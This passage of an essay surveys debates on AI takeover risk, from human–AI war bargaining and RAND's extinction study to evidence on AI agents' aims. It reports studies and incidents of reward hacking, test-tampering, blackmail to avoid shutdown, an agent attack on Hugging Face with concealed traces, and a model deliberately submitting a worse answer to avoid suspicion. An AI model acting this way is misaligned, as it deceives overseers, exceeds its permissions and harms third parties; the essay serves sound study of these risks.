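Both sides also have to know roughly how strong the other is. If the humans in the first example wrongly believed they had an even chance of winning, they would expect 45 from a war and refuse anything less. The AI would still insist on 85, and the two demands add up to more than 100. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper partly inspired by an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, argues that such mistakes are especially likely between humans and AI, because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work.

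The paper also expects commitment problems, since a deal offers little protection if one side will soon be strong enough to break it. A critic of Barnett's argument said this could lead to a sudden attack if an AI with an advantage over humans expected to lose it soon, perhaps because researchers were about to solve alignment or replace the AI with a newer model. Humans might break the deal too. If AI systems lawfully acquired 95% of the world's capital within a few years, governments would be tempted to tax it away, and the AI systems would know that. Barnett agreed that this was a problem and considered it a much stronger argument than the usual ones for a violent takeover.

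His remedy is to give AI systems legal rights, so that they have something to lose. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib similarly argues that AI systems would be less likely to attack if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI that owns nothing, and whose owner can delete it at any time, has very little to lose by fighting. But the same rights would let machines accumulate the wealth that gives people influence. Moravec wanted to keep robots "in disenfranchised bondage" for a similar reason, and relied on engineers to design them to enjoy it.

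Another reply concerns what an AI would lose by going to war. The economist Garett Jones suggested that powerful people today trade with the powerless instead of destroying them, so a superintelligence might too. *AGI & War* responds that people are currently the most valuable part of the economy, so a conqueror who kills them destroys most of what there is to win. That reason for restraint disappears once machines can do the work. A second critic told Barnett that if an AI could eventually harness the energy of whole stars, losing 50 years to a war on Earth might seem unimportant to it.

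Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for a period when many AI systems are about equally strong and still depend on people. His own estimate partly reflects this, since he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, but thought it could be significantly higher in the very long run, when smarter descendants could deal with it. Critics objected, much as Caplan had to Hanson, that 50 years might include thousands of years' worth of machine thinking. Barnett replied that companies often prefer slower models that think better, and that faster economic growth in the past doesn't seem to have made wars more frequent.

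### Living without being needed

Some writers think that people who were safe and had an income would feel free if machines did the necessary work, though they might instead feel useless. Dorf on Law's *The Coming Robot Reckoning* (2016) argues that a rational society would share out what the robots produced and treat the end of necessary work as a liberation. People "would be free to develop their interpersonal relationships and pursue their passions." A Common Dreams essay on guaranteed incomes (2015) asks what people could become if jobs, job-hunting and housework no longer took up most of their useful years.

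Moravec thinks people are well suited to this life. In a good climate, he writes, hunter-gatherers could get several days' food from an afternoon of fishing or picking berries, which office workers now do on a weekend away. They spent the rest of their time with their children, talking or resting. "You'll be able to live anywhere and in any way you want," Moravec told Platt. He expects people with secure incomes to leave the big cities and form communities, or "tribes", with very different customs. Some would imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do, and others would experiment with new ways of living.

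On this view, being worse than a machine at something is no reason to stop doing it. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still play chess. Nearly all players were already worse than some other human, so the computer changed little for them.

People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, but nobody depended on their chess. A nurse may care less about being the best nurse than about having patients who need her. If a machine looks after them better, she can still choose to visit, but that won't make them need her again. Family and friendship are more secure, because people usually want a particular person's company rather than the best available.

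Defenders of a life without work also attach conditions to it. Dorf on Law expresses doubt that everyone will get access to the benefits of automation, and acknowledges that people might spend their leisure in sloth. Common Dreams says the result will be either wonderful or disastrous, depending partly on whether a rich minority keeps the proceeds.

Moravec's favourite examples of comfortable idleness were the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers filled the role of robots and most citizens seemed happy just to live their lives. He noted that the danger was poorer neighbours. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, one of his examples, three years before he wrote, and Kuwaitis got their country back because a foreign coalition fought for it.

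People who can choose how to live may still have no say in what happens around them. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of Moravec's book, predicts unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure for humans, but says they might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. Even a well-kept pet has no say in its owner's decisions, such as whether to move house.

Moravec would also restrict people's freedom to enhance themselves, which might give them more say. Anyone who wanted to become much more capable than an ordinary human would have to give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to settle in space. Those who stayed could live however they liked, as long as they didn't try to catch up with the machines.

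## Do AI systems pursue aims their makers did not choose?

MIRI expects training to give an AI system proxies for the goals its developers intended, and expects a capable system to behave well while people can still correct it. Amodei expects training to produce humanlike characters with some strange and occasionally dangerous habits. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect faults, but think limits on access and good monitoring can contain them. Since they all expect AI systems to misbehave sometimes, even many examples of misbehaviour do little to show which view is right.

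Why an AI system misbehaves matters more than the fact that it does. A system can do something nobody wanted without having an aim that stays the same from one situation to the next, just as a student who copies one answer in an exam may not be someone who cheats whenever he can. A system can also have a stable aim that would never lead it to seize power. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 leaves no doubt that systems misbehave. It gives some support to the idea that they have stable aims, and very little to the idea that those aims would lead to a takeover.

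### How often agents cheat

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts a task, a program called a *grader* scores the result, and training makes behavior that scored well more likely. Graders make mistakes, and an agent can sometimes score well by exploiting one instead of doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program might change the test so that the program passes.

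In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan started publishing comparisons of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

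The range of cheating rates suggests that training a capable agent does not inevitably produce one that cheats. Two of Google's newer models cheated on 8.0% and 18.6% of tasks, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that executives at those two companies say more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks would get about 80 cases of cheating.

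Measured rates of cheating also depend on how closely people look for it. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for testing models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited each of 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four models an instruction made cheating more common.

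Some of this could be misunderstanding, because an agent may not realise that a shortcut is prohibited. Britain's AI Security Institute tried to exclude such cases by counting only actions that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. It never prompted the models to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. Every model it tested tried to cheat. In at least some runs, the model understood the rule it broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an OpenAI model that raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, and an Anthropic model that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

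Everyday misbehaviour seems to be mostly minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, which a language model sorted into categories. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43% of reports, and reward hacking accounts for 6%. About 79% of the incidents did negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% did severe harm. People are more likely to report an agent that wiped their files than one that renamed a folder, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower.

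### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiment on AI systems acting against people is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. They gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to the email of an invented company. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

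The set-up was very artificial. The researchers deliberately closed off gentler options and gave the model the executive's secret and his plan together, with little else to read. A model that has learned from millions of stories may continue this one as if it were a thriller. Anthropic acknowledged these problems and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The researchers also compared runs by what Claude Opus 4 had written in its reasoning. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the view that the model was only giving the testers the drama they seemed to want, though a model that treats a story as real may still be playing a character in it. The experiment shows that ordinary training had not ruled out blackmail under pressure, but not whether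 the model wanted to survive in a sense that would carry over to a different situation. The result fits Amodei's account of absorbed characters about as well as it fits MIRI's account of subgoals.

### Does training teach a system to please its grader?

To find a stable aim, researchers have to separate motives that normally produce the same behaviour. A model might write good code because users want it or because the grader rewards it, and nobody can tell which by watching the model as long as users and the grader favour the same code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to make what users want differ from what the grader rewards.

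The researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained models on them until the models acted as if the contents were true. One set of documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that preferred double ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared their code. If the first copy used single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points would show that the model followed the grader's preference over the leadership's. A negative difference would show that it followed the leadership's preference.

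The choice of quotation marks makes no difference to how the code runs, so if a model switches style when the grader's supposed taste changes, the reason can't be that one style works better. Because the model learned the grader's taste from the training documents instead of its instructions, it was also less likely to recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each disagreement. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later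 snapshots sided more with the grader whenever it was one of the two authorities. When the disagreement was between two other authorities, such as users and European Union law, the results changed little during training, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to whatever they had read.

The researchers then tested behavior that matters more than quotation marks. In a new task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without it. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

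| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said that honesty was advantageous, the late snapshot was *more* honest than the early one. Anyone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy. A second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

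This is the best evidence so far that training can produce an aim nobody chose, because a similar tendency appeared in areas as different as punctuation, promises and false reports. It is also quite close to what MIRI predicted. OpenAI wanted useful work, measured it with a grader's score, and got a model that partly tracked the score.

These findings may not generalise. The snapshots came from a run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as dependent on the kind of situation, and say a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

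Results from other models vary widely. In one model that outside researchers had trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's taste rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in another it rose only from 2 to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it can't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

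### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Companies train agents on many kinds of task so that they learn general skills, but this variety could also teach them to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

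Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in up to 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000. A habit of asking "what will the grader reward here?" could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a simplified model, that enough variety in tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

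But asking what the user wants is as general a habit as asking what the grader rewards, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over honest helpfulness. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, so much depends on how common those tasks are. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested such cases by building loopholes into four training games, and found that models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

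If flawed rewards can teach bad aims, better rewards might teach good ones, and there is some evidence that they do. The developers of a model called Beam borrowed ideas from population genetics to predict how behaviour would change in training. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they estimate a behaviour's future from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. For the reward itself, they use the equation

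dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward, σ is the spread of rewards among different attempts at the same task, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If every attempt scores the same, σ is zero and training has nothing to select. After fitting the constant on a single run, they compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79. Changes to the reward reduced misbehaviour by about as much as they had predicted.

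OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on other models.

These results are a problem for the view that developers have no real influence over what a system ends up pursuing. They don't completely answer MIRI, because a model that had learned only to please graders would also improve once graders rewarded truthfulness. Højmark and colleagues make this point about safety training in general, which might change what a model expects to be rewarded for without changing its underlying aim. Someone would have to run the false-document experiment on models trained for good traits to find out whether the training changed their aims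 or only their expectations about reward.

### Aims or habits?

An agent with a stable aim should behave in much the same way whatever the agents around it do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested how much other agents affect an agent's behavior, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read one another's submissions.

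Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

On this evidence, the agents' cheating seems to come more from their surroundings than from a fixed plan. But the habit carried over to a new task. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

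Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing such systems by the computations that particular contexts activate and that training strengthens or weakens. One such pattern might be "cheat when cheating seems normal here". A system made up of these patterns could still do a lot of harm, especially if many copies of one model work together, but it is less unified than the single-minded agent in MIRI's argument. MIRI would reply that companies are training models to persist on long tasks, which should make the system more coherent over time.

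### The incidents of 2026

Some agents have misbehaved outside experiments. In the most serious known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account and an independent investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

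The agents were supposed to break into designated targets and submit an answer as proof. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means but kept attacking other systems, looking for ways to defeat a check they expected on whether they had used the intended route. The published description of the test had led them to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader did not make it. Some agents also developed ways to disguise their actions in the record.

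The agents caused a real security breach for the sake of a test score because they had a false belief about the grader. This closely resembles the o3 experiments, except that nobody had planted the belief. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, since even the harmless goal of passing a test gave the agents reason to gain access and hide what they had done. The economists Gans and Holden conclude that closer inspection can lead to better concealment. Where agents can erase the evidence, they recommend making misconduct less worthwhile, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping.

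According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos also describes a case of concealment. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Other incidents reveal less about aims. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that a research model had gained limited internet access, after which the company paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. This was a failure of containment, but it does not show whether the model was pursuing an aim its developers had not chosen, because internet access is useful for almost any task, including the one they had set.

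*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the Hugging Face attack, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The agents at Hugging Face came closer to defeating such monitoring, and AISI expects more capable models to find forms of cheating that are harder to detect.

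### Is it just bad security?

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, rejects the popular fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview for Quillette (Lehmann, 2026), he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but not bite, but he does take agents seriously. He would rather people worried about cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product does harm.

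Kaplan's dismissal and Pinker's point about the wish to dominate answer only a weak version of the fear, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be alive or resentful to do so.

Zack Korman makes a better objection in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), also in Quillette. He discusses an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed Medicare's public inbox. The government has found no evidence that anyone's health records were accessed. Korman thinks the danger here is mundane and that the people warning about extinction make it worse. If you define a superintelligence as a system that can get past any security control, he argues, then security can't help by definition and alignment becomes the only hope. He quotes an OpenAI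 researcher who says much the same.

Korman is right that it is a mistake to infer a danger from a definition. The same mistake appears in the technical literature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that passes every safety test before release and proves misaligned afterwards. It concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. That follows from the definition, but it isn't evidence that any such agent exists.

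Korman is also right that better security would help against the systems that exist now, whatever their aims. But his explanation is incomplete. Weak security may explain how an agent was able to do something it shouldn't have, but not why it tried to or why it hid what it did afterwards. Ordinary software with a security fault doesn't look for ways to hide what it did. Companies need to both fix their security and find out why their agents behave like this.

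### From pleasing a grader to taking over

If some AI systems do aim to please their graders, their reason for doing so matters a good deal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, perhaps by avoiding retraining. The first might be fairly safe as long as people controlled the approval, although at the extreme it could try to seize the grading process. The second, which is the kind of system MIRI fears, would have no reason to go on pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. The false-document method can't distinguish the two, because both follow the grader while somebody is grading.

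How far ahead the aim reaches also matters. Like the system that moves a ball and then stops, an agent that aims only for a good score on today's task has little reason to take over. It would need to aim for good scores next year too, or for something else that lasting power would secure. The Hugging Face agents went much further than their task required, but they were still pursuing the score on that task.

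Researchers who worry that AI systems will pursue unintended aims are fairly cautious in their claims. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and tests. It sets out ways such a drive could lead to human disempowerment, but calls the analysis inherently speculative. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is "far from certain" that systems with these motives will arise, and doesn't expect clear-cut versions of them.

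Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 judged the catastrophic risk from the models it covered to be low. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own products, but outside evidence also supports it. According to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, some agents had come close to being able to set up a minimal operation outside human control, but keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond them.

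MIRI could accept all of this, since its prediction is about much more capable systems. Stronger evidence for that prediction would be a model that repeatedly accepted lower scores, in unrelated settings, to gain influence it could use later. The o3 experiments could not have detected this, because they measured only whose preferences the model followed.

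## Could AI kill every human, and would it have reason to?

An AI system that sought power might lack the means to kill everyone, and might gain very little by doing so even if it could.

### Three ways to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The study examined whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to, and didn't count disasters with survivors. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove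 it.

Nuclear war was the easiest extinction threat to dismiss. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive and might rebuild the population.

Disease worried the researchers more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By the same arithmetic, a disease that spared only one person in a million would leave about 8,000, though they might be too scattered to find each other. But the researchers thought engineered disease could come much closer to killing everyone than any natural plague has. The main obstacle is that the AI would also have to reach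 communities that cut themselves off. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction but couldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length.

The third threat was deliberate change to the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers accepted this as a real extinction threat and called it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" (quoted in The Sociable), but they were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

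So RAND's study doesn't rule out AI killing everyone. It dismissed one threat, left another unresolved and accepted the third as physically possible. It also examined the threats mostly one at a time, and acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, or that one catastrophe might leave a much smaller population that the next could kill.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed, and would fail without any one of them:

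- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running, and to keep acting, after the people who maintained it had died.

Current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down.

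The first requirement on RAND's list is the most doubtful, since people might die as a side effect, as MIRI expects. RAND's researchers rejected accidental extinction partly because an AI changing the climate enough to cause extinction would have to hide this from people, and it could hardly do that unintentionally. This argument assumes people could still stop the AI if they found out.

### Taking control first

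In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND tested the wrong plan, because conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength, manipulating what people believe or hiring them. Afterwards it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose.

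One reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had chosen to study ways of causing extinction, and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of causing it. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill others, and that an AI in control wouldn't need to hurry. I think the Observatory is right. Isolated survivors are a serious problem for an attacker who has to act quickly and in secret, but a much smaller one for a ruler with centuries to look for them.

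It still has to become the ruler, though, and Sienicki and Sienicki help track what that involves by dividing a path to extinction into steps: an AI-driven process causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to preserve what they need to survive or recover. A barrier may stand between one step and the next, such as a monitoring system, a government that can order a shutdown or a remote community with its own food. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI can break out of a test environment is little evidence that it could outlast a fishing village in Greenland.

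RAND concentrated on the last barriers. The Observatory's reply covers the earlier ones and gives examples of how an AI might get past them, but it doesn't show that an AI would. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating barriers as independent. The same government might be responsible for both shutting down a dangerous system and feeding people after a disaster, so its collapse would remove both protections at once. But blocking a single essential step closes that path, even if every other barrier on it is weak.

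### Weapons nobody has thought of

RAND's researchers chose three already known threats. The Observatory objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. A reader replied that even a very clever AI would have limited tools, and asked for one concrete example of what RAND had missed.

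History partly supports the Observatory. Someone in 1900 who listed every way to destroy a city in an instant would have left out the atomic bomb. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people had gone from having no such ability to being able to do it tens of thousands of times over, according to *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. No law of nature protects humans from extinction, either. Some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

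RAND's analysis can therefore show that certain methods would probably fail, but it can't set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. The possibility of an unknown weapon isn't evidence that one exists, however. Any such weapon would have to obey the laws of physics, and somebody or something would have to build it, test it and make enough of it. How much weight to give unknown inventions depends mostly on how much one thinks intelligence can achieve without experiments, and MIRI disagrees with Pinker and Narayanan about that.

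### Machines that need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because its chips need electricity and people run the power stations. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that a superintelligence would understand this and try to preserve humanity, since people are as necessary to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people.

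They also consider how one species has driven another to extinction, whether by competing for the same resources, by hunting or consuming too much of it, or by changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with people for resources at present, since people supply everything it uses. It can't hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

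For this to change, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, making chips, building data centres, laying internet cables and maintaining power stations, along with the logistics that connect them. Richards and colleagues treat each major advance towards such an economy as a checkpoint where people could see the danger growing and step in. Military use provides other checkpoints. If governments started to build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, people should try to stop them whether or not a superintelligence existed.

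The checkpoints are useful because people can observe them. A government can count the mines and chip factories that run without staff, whereas nobody can yet measure whether an AI wants to take over. But a checkpoint protects people only if somebody is willing to stop there, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push firms and countries past each checkpoint in turn.

Dependence also protects fewer people than it seems to. An AI that needed electricians and miners would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the people who feed and train them, but it would not need all eight billion people. If it expected to be safer without those workers, its dependence would give it a reason to help automate their jobs before it did anything hostile. People might welcome that help, and companies would then already have met RAND's fourth requirement for ordinary commercial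 reasons.

Richards and colleagues thought automation of this kind was unlikely for the foreseeable future because robots were improving much more slowly than software, which developers can copy almost instantly. Slow progress in robotics is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show that AI will always need people. The delay would be shorter if AI became good at designing robots.

One of the paper's comparisons weakens its own case. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, the paper describes how plants spread in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Just by growing, the plants destroyed conditions that other species needed. A machine economy that no longer needed people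 could also destroy the conditions they need to survive, without any intent to harm them.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

Once machines could do without people, the question of motive would become more pressing. One hopeful answer is that people take up very little room. The Sun gives off light in every direction, and Earth catches only a tiny part of it. The fraction is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

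πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and still collect 99.99999995% of the light.

Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes far more light, but still only part of what reaches Earth. It seems to follow that an AI with even a slight concern for people would let them live.

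In 2024, Yudkowsky attacked a version of this argument made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so $77 was the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send you the money. Likewise, a superintelligence would need some reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took very little of its resources.

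Arnault does give large sums to charity, as critics pointed out. But he chooses the causes, and there are far more of them than anyone could fund, so his generosity gives any particular stranger little reason to expect money from him. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that cared about people would spare them. He argued that their survival would depend on whether it cared, and hardly at all on the size of the solar system.

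He also didn't expect superintelligences to be content with a few gigawatts each. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argued, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. Some systems might be easygoing, but a single ambitious one would be enough to use up the sunlight the others left. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, so it is weaker for systems with limited goals.

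### How much concern is enough?

The better version of the hopeful argument assumes that AI would care about people a little. Paul Christiano has argued that AI may well be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, an overview of the debate. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since people set aside nature reserves but also keep billions of chickens in cages.

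In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tries to work out how much an AI would need to care about humans to spare them. He assumes that misaligned systems have already taken effectively all power, and that they or their successors want to expand industry as fast as possible. By default, this expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by producing enough heat to boil the oceans. The AI would have to slow the expansion a little to avoid this.

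Greenblatt thinks this delay matters more than the lost sunlight. The universe is expanding, so each month of waiting puts a few distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually obtain. A reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans.

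An AI that gave people a billionth of its concern wouldn't necessarily give them a pleasant life. It might save resources by ruining Earth and keeping them in a shelter. It could save even more by scanning their brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt counts as death if they would object even after thinking it over.

He also lists cases in which slight concern for people would not save them. An impatient AI might consider even a month too long. Several AI systems might be racing each other to expand, so that any that slowed down would fall behind. Or the AI might mean to save people but never get around to it, which often happens when people and organisations care about something only slightly.

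The sharpest objection, from a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that an AI might like people slightly and still prefer whatever else it could do with the resources they need. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents wouldn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They would buy only peaches. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

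Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI might be willing to give up a small share of its resources for people's sake, however much it could otherwise achieve with them. Even fairly utilitarian humans, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy. They don't treat other beings as merely one possible use of their matter. He thinks an AI could easily pick up some of this respect for what others want without any special effort by its developers. His critics replied that humans are a single example, and that they evolved among companions whose goodwill they needed.

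Neither side has much evidence about which kind of concern training would produce. Amodei's account of humanlike characters supports Greenblatt's view, since a system that has absorbed human writing might also absorb the human reluctance to wipe out a weaker people. But another reader pointed out that for an AI to care about people in a way they would recognise, much of its alignment training must have worked, so it probably wouldn't have seized power. If it did seize power, the training probably failed, and any remaining concern might be badly distorted. This reader gave about a 1% chance that an AI would keep people alive because of values it got from training. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons.

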